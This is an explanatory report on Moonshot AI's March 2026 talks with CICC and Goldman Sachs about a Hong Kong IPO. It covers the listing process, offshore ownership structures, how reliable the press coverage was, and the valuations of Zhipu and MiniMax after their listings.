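# Moonshot AI's March 2026 talks with CICC and Goldman Sachs about a Hong Kong listing

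## Moonshot AI and how a Chinese company lists in Hong Kong

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that develops large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, and sells access to them under the name Kimi. On 26 March 2026 the news agency Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had talked with two investment banks, China International Capital Corporation (CICC) and Goldman Sachs, about an initial public offering (IPO) in Hong Kong. An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. Bloomberg's sources, who asked not to be named, described the plan as early and uncertain. China Daily published the text of the story as *Moonshot is said to consider Hong Kong IPO as AI stocks flourish* (2026).

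Moonshot's large shareholders included the internet groups Alibaba and Tencent, the delivery company Meituan, the social network Xiaohongshu and the venture capital firm 5Y Capital. A listing would give them a public price for their stakes and, after a while, a way to sell.

### The company in March 2026

Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua University professor who had worked at Meta and Google, co-founded Moonshot in early 2023. The company's Chinese name means "dark side of the moon", after Yang's favourite Pink Floyd album, according to a later Bloomberg story, *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). In July 2025 the company released its K2 model and turned to coding and agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, according to Caixin's *Moonshot AI gets more into agents with new model* (2026).

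Moonshot's current model when the bankers became involved was K2.5, which it released on 27 January 2026. The model has about a trillion parameters, the numbers set during training, according to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases open-source Kimi K2.5 model with 1T parameters* (2026). Moonshot says it trained K2.5 on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text and images), as Mehta (2026) reported in *China’s Moonshot releases a new open-source model Kimi K2.5*. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), ranked it first among open-weights models, whose parameters anyone may download, and behind only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google overall.

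Moonshot earns money mainly by selling subscriptions to its chatbot and charging businesses and developers to use the underlying models. Subscriptions cost between 49 and 199 yuan a month in autumn 2025, according to AI Agent Index's *Kimi OK Computer*. Sales picked up after K2.5. KrASIA's *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad* reports that Moonshot told prospective investors its paying users had quadrupled and it now took in more abroad than at home. In a January story carried by The Edge Singapore, Bloomberg still judged that Moonshot trailed Zhipu and MiniMax, two rivals that had just listed in Hong Kong, at turning its technology into income.

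An AI developer pays for the computing time to train a model months before the first customer uses it, and then pays for chips and electricity each time someone asks a question. Because K2.5 is free to download, some of its users never pay Moonshot. The research firm Sacra points out in *Moonshot AI* that a new rival model can narrow Moonshot's lead before the company recovers the cost of training its own. In *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, a September article for the news site Semafor, Ruberry (2026) attributed the listing plans partly to the company's need for cash.

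How much cash is harder to establish, because Moonshot had published no prospectus and so no audited accounts. The closest figure to revenue is the $200 million of annual recurring revenue that Bloomberg reported for April 2026. This is an unaudited measure that scales current subscription and usage income up to a year. In March, according to Bloomberg's sources, Moonshot was discussing a private funding round of up to $1 billion, five times its April annual recurring revenue, at a valuation of about $18 billion.

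A funding-round valuation can either exclude or include the new money. If investors agree that a company is worth $90 million and then put in $10 million, its pre-money valuation is $90 million and its post-money valuation is $100 million. The new investors own 10%, and a founder's 50% stake falls to 45%, which is called dilution. Bloomberg did not specify in its March story whether the $18 billion valuation was pre-money or post-money.

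### From talks to trading

Hong Kong's stock exchange, which HKEX owns, and the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), the city's market regulator, both examine a listing. A mainland business also needs clearance from the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC). The law firm A&O Shearman's *Indicative timeline for an IPO in Hong Kong* gives the order of events.

Talks with banks come before anything on that timeline. A company discusses price, timing and structure with several banks, and neither side is committed to an offering until they sign an agreement. Moonshot's March 2026 talks were at this stage. Bloomberg's sources said the discussions were about "working on an offering" and that there might be no IPO.

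The company then appoints one or more sponsors, the banks that prepare the listing application and answer to the regulators for its quality. At least one sponsor must be independent of the company, and the sponsors must send their engagement letters to the exchange at least two months before they apply. Even if Moonshot had signed with a bank on the day of Bloomberg's story, it could not have applied before the end of May. The first reports of an application, including TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026), came in early September, more than five months after the story.

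During those months, the sponsors investigate the business, and lawyers check each statement in the draft prospectus against documents where they can, because directors and sponsors can be liable for an untrue one. Any private funding must be complete at least 28 clear days before the application, or the exchange will hold back the listing until 120 clear days after the money has arrived. The round Moonshot was negotiating in March therefore affected how soon it could list. Private investors often hold rights that ordinary shareholders lack, such as a right to make the company buy back their shares. Buy-back rights must end before the application, and other special rights must end before the listing.

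The application, which practitioners call the A1 filing after its form, contains a nearly complete draft prospectus and forecasts of profit and cash flow. Applicants must normally publish a redacted draft on the exchange's website as soon as they apply (KPMG, 2025). Since May 2025, however, "specialist technology companies", typically young firms that have barely begun to sell anything, may file confidentially under the SFC's *Joint announcement on launch of Technology Enterprises Channel*. A lawyer quoted in South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong exchange's confidential filing option lures tech listing hopefuls* estimated later that year that about half of the eligible technology and biotech companies were doing so.

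It is unclear whether Moonshot qualified for confidential filing in March 2026. At the time, a technology company large enough to pass any of the financial tests for an ordinary listing had to use the ordinary route, where confidentiality required a case-by-case waiver. The exchange opened confidential filing to all new applicants on 24 July, according to HKEX's *Exchange Publishes Consultation Conclusions on Proposals to Enhance Listing Competitiveness* (2026). A technology company may therefore have applied even if no application appears on the exchange's website.

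A China-based company must file with the CSRC within three working days of applying in Hong Kong, wherever the company is registered. The CSRC is supposed to finish its review within 20 working days of receiving complete documents, but in practice it has taken much longer, especially for companies that control their mainland business by contract. Caixin's *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures* (2026) reports that these companies waited 475 days, compared with 252 and 190 days for other kinds of applicant.

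Meanwhile, the exchange and the SFC send questions, the first batch usually within 15 business days, and the company revises its draft until they have no more. The exchange's Listing Committee then holds a hearing to decide whether the company may proceed. A mainland company must show the CSRC's clearance by the hearing. If the committee approves, the company publishes a near-final prospectus. For a confidential applicant, this is the first time outsiders see its accounts, which normally cover three financial years.

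The company's managers then meet investors while the banks collect orders and gauge what price investors will pay. The company registers and publishes the final prospectus, the public in Hong Kong gets at least three and a half days to apply for shares, and the company and its banks set the price. Trading begins shortly afterwards. A lock-up, commonly six months long, prevents some existing shareholders from selling after the listing.

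### Who owns what

The CSRC's slowness with certain applicants has to do with which of three legal forms they take. An imaginary chatbot maker, Lantern, can illustrate all three. Its staff, licences and computers are all in a mainland company, Lantern Beijing. It has a founder and one large investor, a dollar fund, which raises and invests US dollars.

In a red chip, a company registered outside the mainland owns a business that is mainly inside it. The founder and the fund own shares in Lantern Cayman, which is registered in the Cayman Islands and owns the shares of Lantern Beijing, usually through one or two subsidiaries. In the IPO, the public buys shares in Lantern Cayman. All of these shareholders own the Beijing business indirectly, through an unbroken chain of shares.

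A variable interest entity (VIE) structure has the same Cayman company at the top, but that company owns no shares in the business. The founder personally owns Lantern Beijing. Lantern Cayman sets up another subsidiary in China, which signs contracts with the founder and Lantern Beijing. Under these contracts, Lantern Beijing pays its profits to the subsidiary as fees, and the founder gives the subsidiary voting rights and an option to buy the founder's shares. The fund and the public own Lantern Cayman, whose only claim on Lantern Beijing is through the contracts. If the founder breaks them, the shareholders' remedy is a lawsuit.

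In an H-share listing, Lantern Beijing turns itself into a joint-stock company and sells its own shares in Hong Kong, without the Cayman company. The founder, the fund and the public all hold shares in the business itself. Lawyers call this a direct listing and the two offshore forms indirect. Direct listings had become the usual choice even before 2026. CSRC data in ION Analytics' *Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes* show 38 direct and 31 indirect cases for Hong Kong in 2024, then 102 and 29 in 2025.

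Dollar funds have preferred the Cayman company for practical reasons. China restricts foreign ownership in fields such as internet services, and the VIE let foreigners invest in them without holding the restricted shares. The web portal Sina first used the structure in 2000 for its American listing, and Alibaba and Tencent followed. An offshore company can also issue shares with unequal votes and grant stock options more easily, and it has tax advantages, according to Caixin's account of the VIE's history. A fund that sells Cayman shares is paid outside China, while a foreign investor selling shares in an H-share company may be subject to China's foreign-exchange rules, a lawyer told ION Analytics. These advantages mattered less in 2026, as the CSRC pressed companies to give up offshore structures.

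### Moonshot's own structure

Press reports use both offshore labels for Moonshot, sometimes within a few lines. CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) says the company plans to dismantle its "red-chip structure" after failing to win an exemption for its "VIE structure". Much of the confusion comes from differing definitions of "red chip". The Standard's *Moonshot AI plans to restructure corporate framework for HK IPO* defines red chips as holding their mainland assets through share ownership, which would exclude a VIE. Caixin uses the term more broadly, to cover control by shares or by contract, and under that definition Moonshot can be both a red chip and a VIE.

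Moonshot's ownership figures suggest a VIE. Yang personally holds 78.968% of the mainland company, while investors including Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaohongshu and Meituan put more than $2.2 billion into the offshore side, according to Caixin's *China’s Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms’ IPO Paths* (2026). To control the business through shares, the offshore parent would have to own most of the mainland company, but Yang's holding leaves only about 21% for anyone else. Investors are unlikely to have put in that much money without a claim on the business, so contracts must connect the offshore parent to the mainland company. The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing* describes this arrangement, with a Cayman vehicle at the top and the mainland assets held through a VIE. Reuters also found a Cayman Islands link in corporate records,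 in a story The Standard published as *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure*.

Moonshot's public documents add little. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026) lists the provider for mainland users as Beijing Moonshot Technology Co., Ltd. "and its affiliates", but doesn't identify the affiliates. A prospectus would normally describe the contracts that would settle the matter and the exact powers they gave the Cayman company over the Beijing one.

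## What the March 2026 report said about CICC and Goldman Sachs

Bloomberg's sources described the talks with CICC and Goldman Sachs twelve weeks after Yang wrote, in an internal letter of 31 December 2025, that Moonshot was "in no rush for an IPO in the short term", though he did not rule one out. The Chinese technology outlet LatePost reported the letter, and The Star's *China's Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round* (2026) relayed it in English. When he wrote the letter, Moonshot had just raised $500 million at a valuation of $4.3 billion and held more than 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in cash.

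### Bloomberg's claims

In the text that China Daily carried, Bloomberg's sources described Moonshot as "in the early stages of considering" a Hong Kong IPO. A company can consider a listing for months without a board vote or a signed contract. The sources also said Moonshot wanted to tap investors' "growing fascination with AI". That motive is plausible because shares in Zhipu and MiniMax had soared since January, but nobody at Moonshot stated it on the record.

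The claim about the banks is firmer because it concerns something that had already happened and involves named banks. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot "has held talks with" CICC and Goldman Sachs "about working on an offering". "Working on an offering" could mean acting as sponsor or only helping to sell the shares. Bloomberg did not report when the talks took place, who had asked for them or whether Moonshot was also talking to other banks. CICC and Goldman may have been the only two that the sources knew about.

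The sources described the timing only as uncertain and added that the deliberations might not lead to an IPO. Such cautions are common in reports of IPO plans, but the one about Moonshot goes further than some. Bloomberg's *Alibaba-Backed ‘AI Dragon’ MiniMax Plans Hong Kong IPO* (2025), for example, warned in its opening paragraphs only that "details such as valuation and timing could change".

Moonshot was separately in talks to raise up to $1 billion privately at a valuation of about $18 billion, after a round of more than $700 million earlier in the year. Bloomberg indicated that it had already reported these funding talks, and Caproasia, a news site for wealth managers, has an entry dated 15 March with the same two figures. The figures were therefore at least eleven days old when Bloomberg reported the bank talks, and they did not depend on whoever described those talks. They also don't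 indicate the size or price of an IPO, because they were for a private round.

Whether the $18 billion included the new money makes little difference. An investment of $1 billion would buy 5.6% of the company (1/18) if it did and 5.3% (1/19) if it did not.

Bloomberg named Alibaba, Tencent and 5Y Capital as backers but did not report that any of them took part in the talks with the banks or had a view on listing. The story did not mention Meituan or Xiaohongshu, which appear in other accounts, such as Caixin's list of Moonshot's offshore investors. Bloomberg's list was selective, and also left out the venture capital firm IDG Capital, which had led the December round with $150 million, according to The Star.

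Moonshot and Goldman declined to comment, and CICC did not respond. Banks rarely discuss clients or companies they hope to win as clients, so all three reactions would probably have been the same whether the story was right or wrong. Moonshot's silence may be slightly stronger evidence that the story was right, because the company was willing to speak up about some false claims concerning its listing. Caixin reported in April that it had warned the public about fake advertisements for pre-IPO shares. The evidence is still weak, since a company can have many reasons for not correcting a false story.

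The story mentions no mandate (a bank's formal appointment), offering size, target date or application to the exchange. The missing application means very little, because a company still talking to banks has nothing to file. KPMG's *Capital Markets Update* (2026) records that the exchange proposed wider use of confidential filing on 13 March. If adopted, the change would make the exchange's website a less reliable way to check for an application.

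### How much the unnamed sources can establish

Bloomberg attributed the story to "people familiar with the matter", which means at least two people. It did not say whether they worked for Moonshot, a bank, an investor or somebody else, all of whom would have had something to gain. Moonshot was asking private investors for up to $1 billion, and investors are more willing to pay when they can see a way to sell later. A bank competing for the job might want clients to know it was being considered. An existing shareholder would welcome anything that raised the share price in the next funding round. These interests could have affected when the sources spoke and what they mentioned, but they don't suggest that the sources invented the talks.

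The bank talks are the most credible part of the story, because people in the sources' position can know whether a meeting took place. They are less able to know a company's intentions, which may be unsettled or may differ between its founder and its shareholders. The prospect of an IPO is the least certain part, because no source in March 2026 could know whether regulators would approve a listing or what investors would pay.

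In earlier reports on the two rivals, Bloomberg's unnamed sources were right about the city and close on MiniMax's timing, but underestimated the size of Zhipu's offering. In June 2025 they said that MiniMax could list in Hong Kong "as soon as this year", and it listed there on 9 January 2026. In July 2025 Bloomberg's *OpenAI Challenger Zhipu Said to Weigh Shifting IPO to Hong Kong* (2025) put Zhipu's possible offering at about $300 million. Zhipu moved its IPO to Hong Kong and raised about $560 million, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), the law firm that advised the banks.

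This is a good record, but the sample is very small and skewed in its favor, because both companies went on to list. A fair test would include stories about companies that considered an IPO and dropped the idea.

In two older Bloomberg stories, sources said that MiniMax "has hired financial advisers" and that Zhipu "is working with financial advisers". For Moonshot, the sources described only talks "about working on an offering". The weaker wording suggests that Moonshot had not yet appointed either bank, or at least that the sources would not confirm an appointment.

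### Shortened and rewritten versions

Most people who read about the talks probably read the story somewhere other than Bloomberg, and the versions differ. China Daily published its version on the afternoon of 26 March. It kept all the claims about the banks and all the cautions, but left out a passage in Bloomberg's fuller text about Beijing's scrutiny of red chips. Newspapers often cut agency stories, so the omission may not be significant. But the passage contained the main reason to doubt that a Hong Kong listing would be quick. Without it, China Daily's readers learned that the timing was uncertain, but not that Moonshot's legal form might be part of the cause.

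China Daily's version also does not mention Beijing's support for Chinese AI companies. Wallstreetcn's rewrite, *Moonshot AI Reportedly Considering Hong Kong Listing with Valuation at $18 Billion* (2026), describes official policy as significant help for companies like Moonshot but does not mention red chips. Anyone who read only that version would have got a more encouraging picture of Beijing's attitude than Bloomberg's full story gave.

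The rewrites also changed the description of how far the talks had gone. Wallstreetcn wrote that Moonshot had "contacted and negotiated with" the banks, and later that the contact concerned "underwriting matters". Underwriters agree to buy any shares that investors don't, so this is a more specific role than anything in China Daily's text. Wallstreetcn kept the warning that a listing was not guaranteed.

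*Kimi's parent company Moonshot AI considers Hong Kong IPO* (2026), published by BroadChain, made a bigger change. Its full headline includes the claim that Moonshot "has engaged" the two banks, which in finance means hiring them, but the article mentions only "discussions". The mistake seems to come from translation. BroadChain labels its English text as translated by AI, and the Chinese headline uses the verb *jieqia*, which means to approach someone or consult with them about business.

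Two days after Bloomberg's story, Caproasia reported that Moonshot was "planning" an IPO and called the $1 billion a "pre-IPO funding round". That label presents two sets of talks as successive steps of one plan, although Bloomberg's sources had not said that the funding depended on a listing or that a listing would follow it. A short summary on the AllMind AI terminal instead understated what Bloomberg had reported, describing the process as having "no disclosed timing, deal size, or advisers". Nobody had reported an appointment, but the summary left out that Bloomberg had named two banks.

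None of these versions adds a source to Bloomberg's report, so five articles repeating the names CICC and Goldman do not make it more likely to be true.

### The Wall Street Journal on the Cayman company

In the following days, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing sources, that Moonshot might replace its Cayman structure with a mainland or Hong Kong company to prepare for a Hong Kong IPO, according to a summary on the newsletter site Ben's Bites. Moonshot was also planning to raise money at a valuation of about $18 billion, according to the same summary.

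The Journal's account partly corroborates Bloomberg's story. Its sources also connected Moonshot with a Hong Kong IPO, and they described a practical step towards one. The summary does not mention CICC or Goldman, so it is not evidence of the bank talks. The matching valuation adds little support because the figure had already been circulating for about two weeks. Both news organisations relied on unnamed people, so they may have spoken to some of the same ones.

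The choice between a mainland and a Hong Kong company matters because Hong Kong is outside mainland China for company registration. If Moonshot had replaced its Cayman company with a Hong Kong one, it would still have had an offshore structure, which is what the CSRC was examining. Only a mainland company at the top would have allowed an H-share listing. In late March, the Journal's sources had still not ruled out a Hong Kong company, which might not have solved the problem.

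In April, Reuters cited three people familiar with the discussions who said Moonshot was assessing whether it needed to dismantle its offshore structure and had not decided, according to Invezz's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to drop offshore structure for IPO* (2026). The Invezz article also says Moonshot might start the IPO process later in the year. The Reuters report is better support because it gives the number of sources. It also fits both March stories, since it suggests Moonshot was interested in Hong Kong but undecided about what structure it would use.

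The Journal had described a restructuring as possible, and by May Moonshot was planning one. It emailed its shareholders that it would begin dismantling the offshore structure, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). In November, according to Sacra, the Journal reported that Moonshot was moving investors' stakes to its main Chinese operating company. Moonshot had therefore chosen the mainland option.

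### What each bank could offer

CICC is a mainland Chinese investment bank and Goldman an American one. Bloomberg did not explain why Moonshot had approached them, but each had worked for a Chinese AI developer on the two January listings.

CICC sponsored both listings. It was the only sponsor for Zhipu, whose registered name is Knowledge Atlas Technology. Zhipu's notice to the exchange also lists two other Chinese firms, Huatai and BOCOM International, as overall coordinators, the banks that manage the collection of investors' orders and advise on the price and on who gets shares. For MiniMax, CICC and the Swiss bank UBS were joint sponsors, and Goldman and Morgan Stanley joined them as overall coordinators, according to the company's filing as reported in Reuters' *Chinese AI firm MiniMax targets up to $539m in Hong Kong IPO*.

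The two companies also had different legal forms. Zhipu sold H shares in a mainland company, while MiniMax was a Cayman company in which some shares carried extra votes. CICC had therefore just prepared one application of each kind, and that experience would have been valuable in March, when Moonshot still had to choose between them. A mainland bank is also likely to know better than a foreign one what the CSRC will ask for, though no sponsor can promise that the CSRC will clear a listing.

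Goldman was useful more for finding buyers. A Hong Kong IPO normally has two parts, a public offering for people in the city and an international offering for large investors elsewhere. According to MiniMax's notice, nobody outside Hong Kong could take part in its public offering, so foreign funds had to buy through the international one. The law firm Davis Polk's *MiniMax Group HK$4.8 billion IPO* explains that the international offering relied on two American rules. Rule 144A lets large American institutions buy shares that the issuer has not registered with the US securities regulator, and Regulation S covers sales outside the United States. A bank with long-standing relationships among American fund managers can bring in Rule 144A orders that a mainland bank might find harder to get.

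Banks don't always divide the work this way. Zhipu raised its $560 million with CICC as sole sponsor, and UBS's work for MiniMax shows that a foreign bank can sponsor a listing as well as sell shares. Moonshot could perhaps have managed without an American bank for an offering the size of Zhipu's. It would have had more need of one to raise the $3 billion to $5 billion that unnamed sources were discussing by September, between five and nine times what Zhipu raised.

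Hiring a bank would not have made the offering certain. MiniMax's agreement with its banks let the sponsors and overall coordinators withdraw until 8 a.m. on the day trading began if certain events occurred. As far as anyone reported, CICC and Goldman Sachs had not signed any such agreement with Moonshot in March.

### The banks' roles by September

The Next Web's *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*, published after Moonshot released its K3 model in July, described CICC and Goldman as "in talks to work on the offering". The first story had described the banks in almost the same way four months earlier.

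In early September, three unnamed people told Reuters that Moonshot had filed confidentially for the IPO. Reuters' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* also cited unnamed sources as saying that the company was working with "banks including Goldman Sachs, CICC and Deutsche Bank". By that account, both banks in Bloomberg's March story were still involved, and Deutsche Bank, which nobody had mentioned in March, had joined them. Goldman and Deutsche Bank declined to comment, and neither CICC nor Moonshot immediately responded.

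Reuters did not specify each bank's role. The Next Web's *Export controls went after China’s chips* reports that on 4 September Bloomberg named CICC, Deutsche Bank and Goldman as sponsors and added Bank of America as an overall coordinator. If that is right, Goldman had taken on more responsibility than it had for MiniMax, where it was only an overall coordinator.

The September reports also help to date the appointments. If Moonshot had filed by 2 September, when LatePost broke the news, and all three banks were sponsors, the two-month rule for engagement letters means they must have signed by about the beginning of July. But in July, after K3's release, The Next Web described banks as still "in talks". Either that description was already out of date, or one of the September details is wrong. The first is more likely, which would mean CICC and Goldman signed between late March and early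 July.

Only Moonshot, the banks or the exchange could settle the date, and none of them had. When asked about the reports in September, Moonshot said it had no comment and "currently has no information to disclose", according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI to go public in Hong Kong as early as Q4* (2026).

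## What Hong Kong investors were paying for AI companies

According to Bloomberg's sources, Moonshot wanted to tap investors' "growing fascination with AI". In late March 2026, less than three months after Zhipu and MiniMax listed, investors were paying about six times the IPO price for shares in each company.

### The January listings

Zhipu's shares began trading on 8 January 2026, according to HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices*. The company sold 37.4 million new shares at HK$116.20 each, which valued it at about HK$51 billion ($6.55 billion) by Baker McKenzie's calculation. Press reports often give $6.7 billion, probably because they count some shares that Zhipu issued later. A February filing under Zhipu's formal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, records a further 5.6 million shares issued at the offer price under an over-allotment option, which lets the banks sell up to 15% more shares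 than planned. With these, Zhipu raised HK$5.0 billion.

The same filing suggests that demand was uneven at first. CICC was the stabilising manager, the bank that may buy shares in the market to support the price in the first weeks. It bought 722,600 shares at HK$116.10 to HK$116.20 each, all on the first day, so the price had fallen back to the offer price or just below at some point that day. The shares closed about 13% up, according to press reports at the time. By 2 February, CICC had resold its shares at HK$190.70 to HK$262 each.

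MiniMax followed on 9 January. Its price range of HK$151 to HK$165 a share valued it at up to about HK$50.4 billion ($6.5 billion), according to Caixin Global (2026). It priced the shares at the top of the range, and they roughly doubled on the first day, according to press reports. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* reports that 14 cornerstone investors took much of the offering, about HK$2.7 billion. One of them was Alibaba, a Moonshot shareholder. Cornerstone investors commit to buy at the offer price before an offering opens and usually promise to hold their shares for six months.

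Zhipu traded at HK$692 around 19 March, according to the Hong Kong financial site etnet. At that price, its 445.8 million shares were worth HK$309 billion, or about $40 billion at HK$7.8 to the dollar. Press reports in late March gave MiniMax about the same value, which implies a share price of around HK$1,000. That is plausible because MiniMax shares reached a record HK$1,330 that month, according to *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署*, an article on the website of the mainland newspaper Securities Times (证券时报).

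The two companies were together worth about $13 billion at their IPO prices and about $80 billion eleven weeks later. Bloomberg's sources were right that investors had grown more excited about AI since January.

### The wider IPO market

Companies of all kinds were raising money in Hong Kong. IPOs there raised $37 billion in 2025, up 231% from 2024, according to a Reuters report of 18 March that Khaleej Times ran as *Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, 40 companies raised HK$109.9 billion ($14.2 billion), according to KPMG's *Chinese Mainland and Hong Kong IPO Markets* (2026). This was almost six times the total for the same quarter of 2025 and a third of the money IPOs raised worldwide.

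Reuters also reported that more than 530 companies had filed applications to list. KPMG counted only 366 active applications at the end of March, but left out confidential filings. Those probably don't explain the whole gap, since they added only about 60 to the 443 public applications KPMG counted in late June. The Reuters figure may also include applications that had lapsed or had already led to a listing.

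By either count, the queue was long. That shows many companies wanted to sell shares, but it is weaker evidence that investors wanted to buy them all. Moonshot would have been competing with the other companies in the queue for the same investors' money.

Language-model companies made up a small part of the boom. Muyuan Foods and Eastroc Beverage had the two largest IPOs of the quarter. MiniMax came sixth and Zhipu ninth, and together they raised less than a tenth of the total, though chip companies accounted for several of the other large listings. Companies with shares already trading on the mainland raised 61% of the money.

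The two January offerings are also a weak guide to demand for one as large as Moonshot was reportedly considering by September. Even the low end of the reported range, $3 billion (about HK$23 billion), would have roughly matched the largest Hong Kong IPO in the first half of 2026, Victory Giant Technology's HK$23.1 billion offering.

### Value compared with revenue

Investors often compare young, loss-making companies by dividing each one's value by its sales. Moonshot was discussing a valuation of about $18 billion in March, and its annual recurring revenue (ARR) was $200 million in April. At that valuation, investors would have been paying about $90 for each dollar of current yearly sales.

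MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives revenue of $79 million for the year, up 158.9%, with more than 70% of it from outside China. When the company was valued at $40 billion, investors were paying about $510 for each dollar of that revenue.

The sales figure for Zhipu is less precise. In July, *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* described the company as "on track for US$1 billion of annual sales". Investors in March could not have known that, so it is fairer to compare the figure with a valuation from the summer. Zhipu was worth about $80 billion in early June (Dina, 2026, *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*), or 80 times those sales. Moonshot's own ratio had meanwhile risen to about 100, as it was negotiating a valuation of more than $30 billion in June with ARR of $300 million.

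| Company | Value | Sales figure | Value divided by sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, March | $18 billion, private round | $200 million ARR, April | 90 |
| MiniMax, late March | about $40 billion, market | $79 million revenue, 2025 | about 510 |
| Zhipu, early June | about $80 billion, market | $1 billion expected annual sales, July | 80 |
| Moonshot, July | $30 billion, private round | $300 million ARR, June | 100 |

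The table makes Moonshot look very cheap beside MiniMax in March. Some of the difference comes from comparing a multiple of ARR with a multiple of revenue. Suppose a company sells $1 million of subscriptions in January, and its monthly sales grow by $1 million each month to reach $12 million in December. Its revenue for the year is $78 million. Its ARR in December is twelve times that month's sales, or $144 million. If investors value the company at $7.8 billion, they are paying 100 times revenue, or 54 times ARR.

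If MiniMax's sales grew at a steady rate through 2025, they were running at about $120 million a year by the end of December. On that estimate, its March value was still about 330 times sales, so the choice of sales measure explains only part of the gap with Moonshot.

The two measures also differ in who has checked them. MiniMax's *Accountants’ Report on Historical Financial Information*, addressed to its directors and sponsors, covers profit, cash flow and debts for three full years and the first nine months of 2025. Moonshot's $200 million came from unnamed people, and no accounting standard defines ARR. A company can choose a good month to multiply by twelve. It can also include payments that won't necessarily recur, such as those from developers who use its models heavily one month and switch to a rival's the next. Moonshot's ARR rose by half between April and June, so even an honest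 choice of month makes a large difference. With June's figure, the March valuation would have been 60 times sales.

Moonshot's valuation was also set differently from the other two. A few investors were negotiating it privately, probably for shares with special rights, whereas anyone with a brokerage account could help set MiniMax's share price.

### How a few shares set the price of a whole company

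A listed company's market value is its latest share price multiplied by all of its shares, including those that holders aren't allowed to sell. In March, that restriction applied to nearly all the shares of both Zhipu and MiniMax.

Half of Zhipu's shares were not listed. Of the 221 million that were, 178 million had belonged to its investors before the IPO. Only 43 million were new shares from the offering, and buyers of many of these had agreed to hold them for six months. *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* (Chan, 2026) reported that 25.68 million Zhipu shares would become tradeable on 7 July. If these all came from the offering and the earlier investors' shares stayed locked up, only about 17 million shares, or 4% of the company, traded freely before then. At HK$692 each, they were worth $1.5 billion. The $40 billion figure came from applying that price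 to all of Zhipu's shares.

MiniMax's free float, the portion of its shares available to trade, was probably similar in size. The HK$5.5 billion it raised corresponds to about 33 million shares, and cornerstone investors took about 16 million of them. The remaining 17 million were about 5% of the company.

Hong Kong's rules allowed this. Knowledge Atlas Technology's January *Monthly Return for Equity Issuer and Hong Kong Depositary Receipts* (2026) shows that Zhipu had to keep only 10% of its listed class of shares in public hands, or about 5% of the whole company.

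A small float can push up the share price because the people most likely to sell are unable to. An early investor who bought at a fraction of the IPO price might have been willing to sell at HK$400, but the lock-up kept those shares off the market, so buyers had to outbid one another for the few that were available. Investors who thought the price was too high had little chance to bet against it, since that normally means borrowing shares first and there were few to borrow.

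etnet's quote for Zhipu shows the effect. The share price was down HK$50.50, or 6.8%, from the previous close, which took about $2.9 billion off Zhipu's market value. About 1.4 million shares, 0.3% of the company, had changed hands for $123 million. The price had also jumped by about 20% during the day on 24 February, 10 March and 18 March, and each jump added billions of dollars in the same way.

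The $40 billion figure was therefore a poor guide to what investors would pay if a large part of either company came up for sale, as would happen when the lock-ups ended. This does not prove that the figure was too high.

### Prices after March

The two companies' shares moved in opposite directions over the summer. Zhipu's market value passed HK$1 trillion ($128 billion) on 22 June, after the company released its GLM-5.2 model, according to *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026). That was about three times its value in March. MiniMax's shares began to fall quickly after it released its M3 model on 1 June.

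Zhipu's lock-up ended on 7 July, making 25.68 million shares tradeable, or about 6% of the company. MiniMax's ended on 8 July and released 150 million of its 314 million shares, or 48%. On the estimates above, Zhipu's free float became two and a half times as large and MiniMax's about ten times as large.

Chan quoted a broker who expected investors to "lock in some profits". Zhipu fell 14.6% and MiniMax 3.3% on 6 July, before any of the locked-up shares could be sold, which suggests that some investors sold early or that buyers had become more cautious. The next morning Zhipu recovered 5%, while MiniMax fell another 2.3%.

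By September, press reports put Zhipu at about $66 billion and MiniMax at about $15 billion. Zhipu had lost half its June value but was still worth more than in March. MiniMax had lost more than 60% of its value since March.

The size of the lock-ups fits this divergence well but cannot fully explain it, because MiniMax's shares were already falling in June. 证券时报 also blames larger losses, tougher competition and pressure on the supply of computing power. Zhipu had not yet faced the same test. Its early investors held shares in a mainland company, and a Hong Kong securities professional quoted by Khaleej Times said such shares were locked up for 12 months. If that applied to all of them, their 178 million listed shares could not be sold on the market until January 2027.

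MiniMax's share price kept falling through the autumn. Mainland investors, who can buy Hong Kong shares through a trading link between the exchanges, bought HK$596 million more of its shares than they sold over three days in mid-November, but the price still dropped by a fifth. On 25 November it closed at a record low of HK$87.40, 93% below the March peak and 47% below the IPO price.

MiniMax's share price then nearly doubled in seven trading days. The company released its M4 model on the evening of 3 December, and the next day its shares rose more than 45% before losing much of the gain. Zhipu's shares rose 19% that morning, then briefly fell below the previous day's close. Figures in *MINIMAX-W涨超8%* (2026), a price report by the business news service Yicai (第一财经), imply that MiniMax closed on 4 December at about HK$155, slightly below its IPO price.

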